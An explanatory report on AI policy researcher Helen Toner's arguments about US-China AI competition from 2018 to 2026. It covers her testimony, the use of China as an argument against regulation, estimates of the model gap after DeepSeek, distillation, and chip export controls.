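# Helen Toner's views on the US-China AI race

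## 2018 to 2019: the first arguments against the arms race framing

Helen Toner is an AI policy researcher who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. She spent nine months of 2018 in Beijing learning Mandarin and studying the Chinese AI industry, as she recalled in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025). She has worked at CSET since its founding in January 2019, and sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until November 2023. Georgetown appointed her interim executive director of CSET from 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and CSET now lists her as executive director.

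Toner accepts that the United States and China compete over AI, but since 2018 she has disputed calling this competition an arms race, meaning a contest that one side must win. People often use that framing as a reason to move faster or regulate less. Its strongest version describes a winner-take-all race, in which the first to cross the finish line gains a lasting advantage and second place is worth little.

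In 2018 the AI systems people had in mind recognised faces, translated speech and recommended products. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text to produce text, like the ones behind ChatGPT, were not yet at the centre of the argument. Several other terms come from the later debate. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Training and running them takes compute, meaning computing power, mostly from specialised chips. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it, in this case AI chips and the machines that make them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though Toner told ChinaTalk that the concept is "messy and contested".

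### The reply to Kai-Fu Lee

The most detailed case for Chinese supremacy in AI at the time was *AI Superpowers*, a book by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Microsoft's research lab in Beijing and then Google's business in China. Lee expected China to match or overtake the United States soon. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, a Fortune article on the book, gave the timeframe as within a decade.

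In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review essay for Foreign Affairs, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding admired Lee's account of the Chinese technology industry but rejected most of his forecast. Lee based the forecast on two shifts. He thought that deep learning, the family of algorithms behind recent progress, was a single breakthrough, that the hard research was largely over, and that the remaining work was to turn it into products. In his view, China had the hungry entrepreneurs and the many good-enough engineers to do that. He also thought that data now mattered more than elite talent, and that China had more data.

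The reviewers disagreed with Lee that the research behind AI was mostly done. They argued that the ideas behind deep learning were decades old and that progress had come from a series of small and medium-sized innovations, helped by faster hardware and bigger data sets. They saw these innovations as continuing. If so, the country with the stronger basic research keeps an edge, and Lee himself conceded that this was the United States. LLMs later came out of this kind of research, which supports the reviewers' argument.

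Their third objection was to Lee's faith in Chinese state projects. Other analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as proof that Beijing knows how to build strategic industries. Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung alone had put nearly $27 billion into its chip business in 2017. They added that large Chinese science projects have often moved money from good laboratories to well-connected ones. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because the fund's slow spending in its first four years is little guide to what the money would do later.

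The reviewers feared that overestimating China would feed a Cold War mindset and lead governments to field accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous capabilities by mistake. Lee had warned against zero-sum thinking in his last chapter, but they thought the warning came too late in a book with that title and tone. They still wanted Washington to fund basic research, act against illicit technology transfer and regulate in a way that supported the industry.

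The claim that race thinking causes accidents doesn't depend on the claim that China was behind, so it could hold even if China caught up. A hardliner could also accept that China was behind but argue that, because it was investing heavily, the US should press its advantage immediately. The reviewers had no full answer to that. They asked only that anyone choosing the harder line base that choice on solid intelligence and keep the dangers in mind.

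### Data is not "the new oil"

Lee had called China the "Saudi Arabia of data". The reviewers granted that China had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, but they objected to the comparison with oil. Unlike oil, which can run any engine, a data set mostly helps with questions about the thing it describes.

Toner explained this the following June in written testimony for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). She wrote that AI systems recognise patterns, so they need examples that contain the relevant pattern. In the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a podcast from August 2019, she said that records from the shopping site Taobao make a company very good at predicting what people will buy there, but don't help it analyse overhead images. The Pentagon wanted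 its AI programme Project Maven to do that kind of analysis.

She had other reasons for doubt. Staff at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had described data stuck in separate departments. American companies have a smaller home market but users all over the world. Some systems need no collected data. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became stronger than the version that had started from human games. Toner also thought the United States was better placed on military data, since it has far more bases, vehicles and sensors in more kinds of terrain.

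Weak privacy law was therefore not much of an asset. Chinese privacy law was also stronger than Americans assumed. A national standard, the Personal Information Security Specification, had taken effect in May 2018. Its drafters modelled it on Europe's data protection regulation but made it somewhat easier on business. It protected consumers from companies but did not restrain the state. Toner instead saw a risk that China could shape privacy practice worldwide by regulating before the United States did, because multinationals tend to build one compliance system and reuse it.

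LLMs have since weakened part of this argument. A model trained on text about nearly everything can handle many tasks, so data turned out to be more general than Toner suggested. Her conclusion holds up better than her premise, because the payment and delivery records that Lee prized are not what makes an LLM good at writing code.

### The 2019 testimony

Congress created the commission in 2000 to look for risks to the United States in its dealings with China, so it was unlikely to play them down. Toner appeared before it on 7 June 2019 with Jeffrey Ding, her co-author on the review, and Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military.

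Toner started from the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, which is what economists call a technology that can change every sector, as electricity did. Officials were used to "dual-use" technologies such as rocketry and nuclear energy, where military uses are a large part of the whole, but they are only a small part of a general-purpose technology. A month later, in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), she applied this to talk of a race. She argued that AI can't be counted the way a country's nuclear weapons can, and that asking "who will get AI first?" is as odd as asking who would get electricity first. She thought it made more sense to ask who will use AI widely, and for what. She also suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" to check whether a sentence still makes sense, a test she thought came from the law scholar Ryan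 Calo.

The analogy has limits, because a technology without a finish line can still reward those who adopt it early. Wiblin remarked in the same conversation that rich countries probably electrified earlier, and that this may have helped their colonial ambitions.

Toner warned that because AI is a general-purpose technology, broad restrictions on AI research would backfire in two ways, each making the other worse. American labs build on each other's published results and on foreign partnerships, so limits on sharing would slow the labs and reduce their market share. Researchers would also leave. Canada and the United Kingdom were recruiting, Chinese and Russian scientists could go home, and even patriotic Americans might see no reason to stay for the sake of a mostly civilian technology. Export controls would have driven away more researchers, because American rules treat a foreign national's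 work on a controlled technology inside a US lab as a "deemed export".

She did not oppose all controls. She urged the commissioners to adopt a test from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, under which a technology deserves tighter control when three conditions hold:

- It is essential to military technology, and not just something that armed forces happen to use.
- Few people understand it outside a small group of experts in the United States or like-minded countries.
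- The United States is truly ahead, and nobody develops the technology in countries without similar controls. Otherwise foreign firms will design American parts out of their products and take the market.

Sacks had written the test for export controls, and Toner applied it to research partnerships too. She said the vast majority of AI research meets none of the conditions. The test allows narrow controls, and Toner later supported some on chips.

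Toner illustrated how ordinary most partnerships were with a round of 40 grants from Microsoft's Beijing lab, 23 of which went to Chinese institutions. She listed the topics of the first five Chinese grants by author's name, a small sample that included rehabilitation, machine translation and picking out objects in video. Kania said on the August podcast that a couple of joint papers by Google researchers and Chinese colleagues had dealt with sensitive subjects such as target recognition, although she too opposed a general ban.

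### What the commissioners asked

James Talent, a former senator, raised the concern that Beijing could let Americans pay for the research and then take the results. Toner shared the concern but thought AI differed from technologies such as rocket fuel, where a researcher can take a formula home and use it immediately. Taking AI research home would not reproduce the position of Google or Facebook, whose free software platforms, TensorFlow and PyTorch, were the ones AI researchers used everywhere, including in China.

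Kenneth Lewis asked much the same about Chinese students. Toner replied that nearly all interesting results were already on the internet, so a student would learn little in America that was not available in Beijing. If everything is public, keeping students out protects nothing, but that openness also helps China catch up. Her reply also depended on open publishing, and the companies with the best models have since become much more secretive about how they build them.

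Roy Kamphausen doubted that the success of global companies should count as America's success, since they are not national champions like China's. Toner answered that American commercial and political conditions had produced these companies, and that Amazon and Microsoft were both bidding for a huge Pentagon cloud contract. She thought people in Washington made too much of Google's withdrawal from Project Maven.

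Thea Lee came closest to the race framing when she asked whether there would be an inflection point, a day when the country would wake up and find it was too late. Toner said there might never be a clear one. She compared AI to earlier waves of better software, which had changed society and warfare enormously without a single decisive moment. She thought the Pentagon most needed to fix how it buys software and manages data. Kania was more concerned and recommended watching talent, where China might have a major advantage in 10 or 20 years.

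Jeffrey Fiedler made the best empirical objection. He said the US government had a poor record of judging how fast China could do things and had been wrong about the pace of its military modernisation. Toner conceded this to Wiblin and Harris that summer.

### Immigration

Toner most wanted to protect the United States' advantage in people, which a country can hold on to even if AI research is open and mobile. In her written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, she reported that 59% of computer scientists with doctorates working in the United States came from abroad, as did 51% of those with master's degrees. More than 85% of Chinese and Indian doctoral students in computer science and engineering said they intended to stay after graduating, and almost as many did. These figures cover computing in general around 2015, not AI in particular, but they are the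 most direct figures in the testimony on who does the work.

The United States was instead placing new limits on legal immigration, and Chinese students faced long delays. Toner called restrictions on top Chinese researchers "a dream come true for the Chinese government" and said they were more valuable to Beijing than its own recruitment schemes. She proposed lifting the caps on skilled-worker visas or green cards for AI workers, giving students a clear path to permanent residence and cutting processing times. She also asked for more money for basic research and for technical standards.

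The espionage objection has substance. Kania told the hearing that, by some estimates, China had sent several thousand military scientists to study abroad, and her opening statement said that some concealed who they worked for. Toner agreed that the government should turn away applicants with strong ties to institutions of concern, but she believed they were a very small minority and that delaying everyone to catch them did more harm than good. When Lewis asked how many Chinese students and researchers were working on AI in the United States, neither Toner nor Kania could give a number.

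### Xinjiang

Toner's most contested claim was that the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, in western China, should not be closely tied to the debate on AI. She called the abuses horrific. But in her view, the technology, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, was a simple application of widely available tools, and much of the system relied on checkpoints, phone searches and informers. She saw the Communist Party's will to oppress as the deciding factor. She argued that measures to keep the technology out of Chinese hands would fail and would hurt American research, so Washington should aim to condemn the abuses.

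Fiedler asked Toner if she would bar American investment in companies that surveil people in Xinjiang. Toner first said the idea deserved consideration, but that she did not know enough to answer yes or no. Fiedler complained that everyone will sanction a cattle prod, but people raise "all kinds of intellectual arguments" about anything less direct. Toner then restated her answer, saying such a ban should probably be at the top of the list. Kania said she disagreed with her colleague. She said that surveillance technology was at the heart of the repression, and that even where it was incomplete, people's fear of it was real and kept them from speaking.

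Toner had partly conceded to Fiedler, and their exchange shows a gap in her argument. It may be impossible to keep facial recognition from China, but a government can still stop its own citizens from financing the firms that sell it to the police.

### Schmidt's forecast

The 2018 review also quoted a 2017 forecast by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

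In August 2019 Toner told the Future of Life Institute that it was "not at all clear" that China had caught up with the United States in any meaningful way. Even the Belfer Center's *The US-China Race for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay meant to raise alarm about Chinese progress, described China overtaking the United States as a prospect for the next decade.

The second date was wrong too. American companies still had the most capable models at the end of 2025, and still do in December 2026. One American complaint in 2026 was that Chinese firms were using "distillation", training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, to replicate advanced American AI. The complaint, on which CSET records Toner commenting, implies that the Chinese firms were behind.

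Schmidt was more accurate about direction. The best Chinese models now trail the best American ones by months, a smaller gap than a reader of the 2018 review would have expected, though the review contained no dates of its own to check. The decade in Chandler's account of Lee's book ends in 2028, and Schmidt's last date is 2030.

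## 2023 to 2026: China as a reason not to regulate AI

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Congress began discussing how to regulate LLMs, and some people in the industry warned that rules would help China. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that one danger of regulation was that "you slow down American industry" while China or somebody else moves faster. The same month, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said that the American position was "relatively precarious" and that the country had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt had said in 2021 that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

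Toner replied in June 2023 with *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, a Foreign Affairs article she wrote with Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, her co-author on the 2018 review. They agreed that it would be bad for the United States to cripple its AI industry while Chinese companies worked unrestrained. But, as CSET notes in its summary of the article, they thought these fears were overblown because Chinese LLMs were behind and relied heavily on American research.

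### The 2023 article

Chinese researchers had told Toner, Xiao and Ding that their country's LLMs were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. Chinese labs mostly reproduced and adjusted work from abroad. The article compared them to cyclists riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would probably slow down if the leaders did.

The three thought headlines had obscured this. Forbes had praised WuDao 2.0, a 2021 model from the Beijing Academy of AI, for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that determine how it processes information, and adding more does little without more data and compute. WuDao also reached its total by combining several models. Baidu used prerecorded examples to launch Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, and early users found that it struggled with basic maths and translation.

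Chinese developers also depended on American hardware. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese LLMs built with chips from the American company Nvidia and only three built with Chinese chips. One of those three, Huawei's PanGu-α, seemed to have used much less compute than was best practice.

Censorship was another handicap, because Chinese developers had only crude ways to stop an LLM from raising forbidden subjects, and these made it less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's LLMs were not even allowed to count to 10, because eight and nine recall 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests.

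The three drew a comparison with the Cold War, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength led American officials to make policy around a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. The comparison is a fair warning against overestimating a rival, but it isn't evidence about China. As Jeffrey Fiedler had told Toner at the 2019 hearing, American officials had also misjudged how fast China could modernise its armed forces.

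The article claimed that China was years behind and that American regulation would not hand it the lead. It based the second claim partly on the first, arguing that even if rules did slow American companies, China was too far behind to surge ahead. That argument weakens as the gap shrinks. Three other arguments do not depend on the size of the gap: well-designed rules need not slow anyone down, China regulates its own companies, and followers slow down when the leader does.

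### China's own rules

Chinese rules in force since January 2023 required providers of generative AI to "dispel rumors" that people spread with their products. A draft from April would have gone further by requiring developers to verify that an LLM's training data and output were true. Toner, Xiao and Ding expected this to cause serious problems for companies that train on text from all over the web.

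The final rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, came out in July 2023, a month after the article. Regulators had softened this part of the draft. The draft required developers to ensure that training data was true and accurate, but the final rules required them to take effective measures to improve its quality. The final rules also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. They kept political censorship, and they still required security assessments for services that could sway public opinion.

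Toner was right that Chinese companies work under real restrictions, but the article relied on draft rules that Beijing later loosened. The change also supports her opponents' argument a little, since it suggests that Beijing will loosen its rules when they threaten to hold the industry back.

### The Senate hearing of September 2024

Toner returned to the subject at the end of *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Most of the testimony dealt with the race among American companies to build AGI. She wrote that people often treat the fear of losing technological leadership to China as "a knock-down argument" against any regulation, but that the argument is much weaker than it looks. She considered Chinese companies "far from being poised to overtake the United States".

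Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked her to expand on this. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Toner answered that competition with China was an important consideration but that people used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said China was regulating its AI sector quite heavily and struggling with a weak economy and limited access to advanced chips. She also disputed that rules and innovation conflict. Surveys had found that consumers were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, so rules that made people trust AI more could help sell it.

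She proposed six measures:

- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems
- research on how to measure AI and make it safe
- independent audits
- protection for whistleblowers
- more technical expertise in government
- clearer liability for harm

Toner told the senators that these measures would "in no way impede further innovation". The claim is plausible for whistleblower protection and research money but too strong for the rest, because her written testimony suggested making audits compulsory for some systems, and audits and lawsuits both take up companies' time.

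Another witness, David Evan Harris, who used to work at Facebook, gave an example that could support either side. In 2018 Facebook cut back on viral videos for the good of its users, and the audience went to Chinese-owned TikTok. Harris concluded that voluntary restraint fails and that companies need binding rules. A binding American rule would also have covered TikTok in the United States, but it would not have stopped a Chinese company from gaining customers in other countries.

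### Who uses the argument

Toner's description of China as an all-purpose excuse fits a good deal of lobbying. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy outlet Transformer, traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the American Edge Project, a group with funding from Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead.

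OpenAI also used the argument to ask for more than lighter rules. When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to China, according to Transformer. The proposals included building data centres faster and loosening copyright limits on training data. Altman had told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

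Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), also funded CSET, which the article lists among the groups that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's fear of losing to China. According to the article, some people who make the argument do believe it. Companies' interest in the argument is a reason to check it, but it may still be true.

The lobbying weakens one point in the 2023 article. Toner, Xiao and Ding contrasted AI companies, which were asking Congress for rules, with social media companies, which had resisted regulation. By 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China take the lead.

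### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and it beat OpenAI's best model, o1, on several benchmarks. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment".

Toner disagreed, telling Fortune, "So far, DeepSeek is acting as a fast follower, not leading the pack" (Goldman, *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip exports*). A fast follower quickly reproduces advances that others made first. Toner said China was doing this well, but that it was "clearly wrong" to imply that China was ahead.

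R1 was also a less sudden advance than it seemed. The newsletter SemiAnalysis later combined several benchmarks into one score and found that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had almost matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 against 95.5. That was 18 months after Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China trailed by "years, not months".

In an interview with 80,000 Hours in September 2025, Toner said the estimate of two to three years was "clearly not right anymore". She put the gap at six to 12 months and said the smallest so far had been three months, between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek's speed had surprised her, but she repeated a point by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that the first reasoning models used little compute and would be the easiest to copy. She stood by the article's main point about regulation.

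Some of her dates were inaccurate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI models, dates the preview version of o1 to 12 September 2024. R1 followed 130 days later, but only five weeks after the full version of o1, which Epoch dates to 17 December.

Toner also recalled that OpenAI had previewed its next reasoning model, o3, in December 2024 and released it in January. Epoch AI dates the release to 16 April 2025. She may have been thinking of the smaller o3-mini, which Epoch AI dates to 31 January. As far as she knew, no Chinese company had shown anything as good as o3 by September, and she took this to mean a gap of about nine months. The gap is about nine months if counted from the preview, but five if counted from the April release.

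### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into a single index and found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, and the average of seven months is within the range Toner gave in 2025. The 14-month maximum suggests that the estimate of two to three years was already too high in 2023.

Most other estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. This comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the countries, since Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can handle.

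The most recent figure is a lag of 93 days, from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on 3 December. The best open-weight model was then Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The first public closed model to reach its score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 93 days before Raschka's article. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew only because a month had passed. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

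Some of this closeness may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to general ability.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the Index found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025 and that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March 2026. The finding that the lead changed hands conflicts with Epoch's index. The 2.7% lead is harder to compare because it isn't measured in time. On Raschka's index, Kimi scored about 8% below the best closed model and was three months behind.

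By most of these measures, the gap is now shorter than Toner's estimate of six to 12 months. The private benchmarks still support her range, and none of the measures supports a gap of years.

### Distillation

American companies blamed the small gap on distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that the method is ordinary in itself. Google uses it to make small, cheap versions of its own models. But Anthropic had reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, in order to train competing models. This broke Anthropic's terms of service.

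Toner saw "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation, but she thought it unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they kept up. Distillation mostly produces training data. It can speed up or replace some stages of development, but it can't copy a whole model. Copying a whole model requires stealing the file that contains its parameters, and Toner considered protecting those files a higher priority than preventing distillation. She told the senators that Chinese scientists were "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on theft alone.

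Others put more weight on distillation. Just Security, a law and security journal, argued that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee of an "illicit campaign". The think tank CNAS (2026) warned that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may be about to speed up AI research. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of using distillation to copy from Anthropic, but kept defending open-weight models in general. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replied that the industry widely accepts the technique.

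Toner acknowledged that public evidence can't settle how much distillation matters. The 16 million exchanges show effort, but not how much they improved the Chinese models. She wanted American companies to share information about attacks and the Justice Department to assure them that this would not break antitrust law. Measures aimed only at distillation could lock out legitimate customers or take staff away from spotting Chinese cyberattacks.

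Distillation strengthens the evidence for the slipstream argument of 2023. If Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models, slower progress by American companies gives them less to learn from. But by Toner's account distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, so a pause in the United States would slow China less than it slowed American companies.

### Rules when the lead is months

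The case against Toner is stronger now than in 2023. A rule that delays each American model by four months would leave most of a three-year lead intact but eliminate a three-month one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar argument after R1's release. He said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, because Biden's administration had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same.

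The number of laws could also slow companies down, even if each law is mild. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee in April 2025 that state and local AI laws threatened to become an unworkable patchwork. The institute's *Testimony in Review* (2025) counted more than 900 proposals that year.

In response, Toner asks for rules that would take companies almost no time to follow. In her 2026 testimony, she listed what companies should disclose: the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals they train a model to pursue, why they think their precautions are sufficient, and how far they have automated their own research. Little of this overlaps with the secrets a rival would want, such as a model's design or training recipe. Companies could show the most sensitive parts only to the government or to an auditor working on their premises.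 Spies can already try to steal this information from the companies, so sharing it adds less risk than it seems to.

Toner told Hawley that it was "very important" for the American AI sector to stay ahead, but that this would not benefit the country if it meant "AI overrunning the entire planet" (CSET, 2026). At the same hearing, she told Senator Dick Durbin that the mismatch between AI's strategic importance and the government's small role in developing it was "truly unprecedented", according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing on Chinese IP Theft* (2026).

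Her reply works well for disclosure rules but less well for rules that delay a release, such as a licence or a compulsory test, where the size of the American lead does matter. Supporters of such rules would have to argue that the danger justifies losing some of that lead. California offers some evidence about milder rules. Toner told ChinaTalk that the debate over SB 1047 had been "awful", but that a year later the state convened a panel, adopted its recommendations and passed a less controversial bill. American companies are still ahead, but the bill faced so little opposition that it is weak evidence of what a stricter one would do.

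The shrinking gap also makes two of Toner's goals for open-weight models harder to reconcile. She told 80,000 Hours that American companies should offer open models roughly as good as the best in the world. But she also wanted "precautionary friction" for the most advanced models, a delay of perhaps six, 12 or 18 months for testing before anyone can download them. When China was six to 12 months behind, a company could do both. Now that the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, an American company that waited even six months would release a weaker model than the Chinese one. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by Raschka's count.

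## 2019 to 2026: chip export controls

In 2019, Toner warned against broad restrictions on AI research but did not rule out narrow controls on hardware. She told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that CSET's early work on chips focused on semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), the machines that make chips, rather than the chips themselves. She sees a "really solid case" for controlling some of the machines but is less sure about controlling the chips.

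In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced chips and of American machines for making the most advanced logic chips. According to Lawfare, suppliers needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse.

### Light bulbs and lithography machines

Toner judges an export control by asking what the other country will do instead. A government that bans light bulb exports to another country only hurts its own light bulb makers, because the other country can buy bulbs elsewhere.

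Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest ones. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Toner says that if ASML can't sell to China, China has no other supplier and would find it very hard to create one. She says much the same about chip design software, which comes mainly from American companies.

Controls on such chokepoints slow China's effort to build its own chip industry, so China stays dependent on American chips. Toner thinks they do this without angering Beijing much or harming the Chinese economy. This reasoning works best if China can still buy the chips, because withholding them too would leave China with less to depend on and more reason to make its own. Washington's policy of exporting advanced chips while blocking tools for making older ones makes sense by Toner's argument about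 machines, though Sinica Podcast's *Paul Triolo on Nvidia* listed it as a "strategic contradiction".

Toner regrets that the debate over chips drew attention away from chipmaking machines. In her view, officials had not implemented the controls on those machines rigorously, and her colleagues questioned many of the licences officials granted.

Later evidence supports her complaint. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) looked at deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV. They concluded that in 2026 China's several hundred DUV machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. They want controls based on what a machine can do, a presumption against sales anywhere in China, and limits on servicing the machines already there.

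Their finding also shows that a country cut off from the best machine can still make useful AI chips with the second best. CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* discussed December 2025 reports of a Chinese EUV prototype. A prototype is a long way from mass production, but ASML's monopoly may not last.

Congress is now turning back to chipmaking machines with the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects it to pass by the end of the year.

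### "We've paid the price"

Toner gave her clearest view on chip controls in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips designed to fall just within the 2022 limits, before the US banned those too. Some observers took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls did not work, and Toner thought Nvidia might use it to persuade Trump to revoke them.

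Toner told Goldman that she had "mixed feelings" about the export controls and that it was an "open question" whether they were wise. But she said revoking them would be a "huge victory" for China. In her view, the United States had already "paid the price", because the controls had alerted China to the strategic value of chips and encouraged companies worldwide to avoid American components. She wanted the government to focus on enforcing them.

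It can make sense to keep controls that were a mistake to introduce, if reversing them would not undo the harm. China would still know that Washington could cut off its chips, and foreign companies that had redesigned their products to avoid American parts might not switch back. Washington would give up the benefits of the controls and get little in return. Keeping the controls for this reason is not the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because of what has already been put into it.

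But some costs continue. Each year of controls costs American companies sales and gives Chinese customers another reason to buy from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Toner's argument works only if the future benefits exceed these future costs, which is close to the question she called open.

The Trump administration later reversed part of the policy. It announced a ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, then allowed sales in July in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*. In December, Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200. In January 2026, the government began reviewing export license applications case by case instead of presuming denial. CNAS (2026) calculated that the new limit on sales would let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s.

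China bought few, if any, of the chips in the months that followed. In May The Washington Times reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had testified that no sales were final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, Nvidia had licences for limited quantities but did not expect meaningful shipments soon.

This supports Toner's claim that a reversal would not restore the old position, since Beijing kept pursuing self-reliance. It also suggests that "huge victory" is too strong, at least for a partial reversal, because Beijing was in no hurry to benefit. Toner had suggested in September 2025 that China's refusal of Nvidia chips might be a bargaining position. That remains possible, and China could refuse them more easily because its companies could also rent or smuggle American chips.

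Toner's April 2026 Senate testimony dealt with distillation, while her CSET colleagues addressed the chip sales. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, warned that Washington might be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability.

### What the controls are for

Toner complains that US policymakers have never agreed on what the controls should achieve. Hostility to China was one of the few things both parties shared, so a measure that would hurt China could win support without anyone saying how to tell if it worked. She told 80,000 Hours that the official aim had changed twice.

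Officials at first justified the controls by citing China's military and its human rights abuses. By that standard, the controls succeed if Chinese weapons and surveillance get worse. Toner thought large data-centre chips were an odd target for that purpose, because drones carry much smaller chips and image recognition does not need a giant cluster.

The government then said it wanted to stop China from building very advanced AI. Success would mean China had much less compute and weaker models. Toner finds this the most sensible aim because limiting large collections of the best chips is a reasonable way to pursue it.

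David Sacks instead defined winning as a larger American share of the chip market. By that measure, every American chip sold to China is a success, though someone trying to limit Chinese AI would count it as a loss.

Toner's sequence is slightly too simple, because advanced AI was a motive from the start. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2022, a month before the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies like AI. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who called the link between chips and AI progress "the real cause" of the controls. At first, it was mostly the public explanation that changed, but Sacks's aim implied a different policy.

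The best argument for that policy is that switching software platforms is slow and expensive, so Chinese developers who stay with Nvidia may remain customers (ITIF, *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, 2025). But this depends on Beijing's cooperation. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) proposes a compromise in which Washington limits China's total compute instead of keeping its chips a generation behind. That would give officials a number to check, which Toner says the debate lacks.

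### How many chips Huawei can make

Toner thinks people pay too much attention to what a new Chinese chip can do and too little to how many China can produce. Her main example is Huawei. American rules barred TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the world's most advanced chips, from manufacturing for Huawei. Huawei placed orders through a front company, and TSMC made a large stockpile of advanced dies. Huawei then marketed the resulting chips as evidence of its own skill, though Toner said they were closer to evidence of the opposite.

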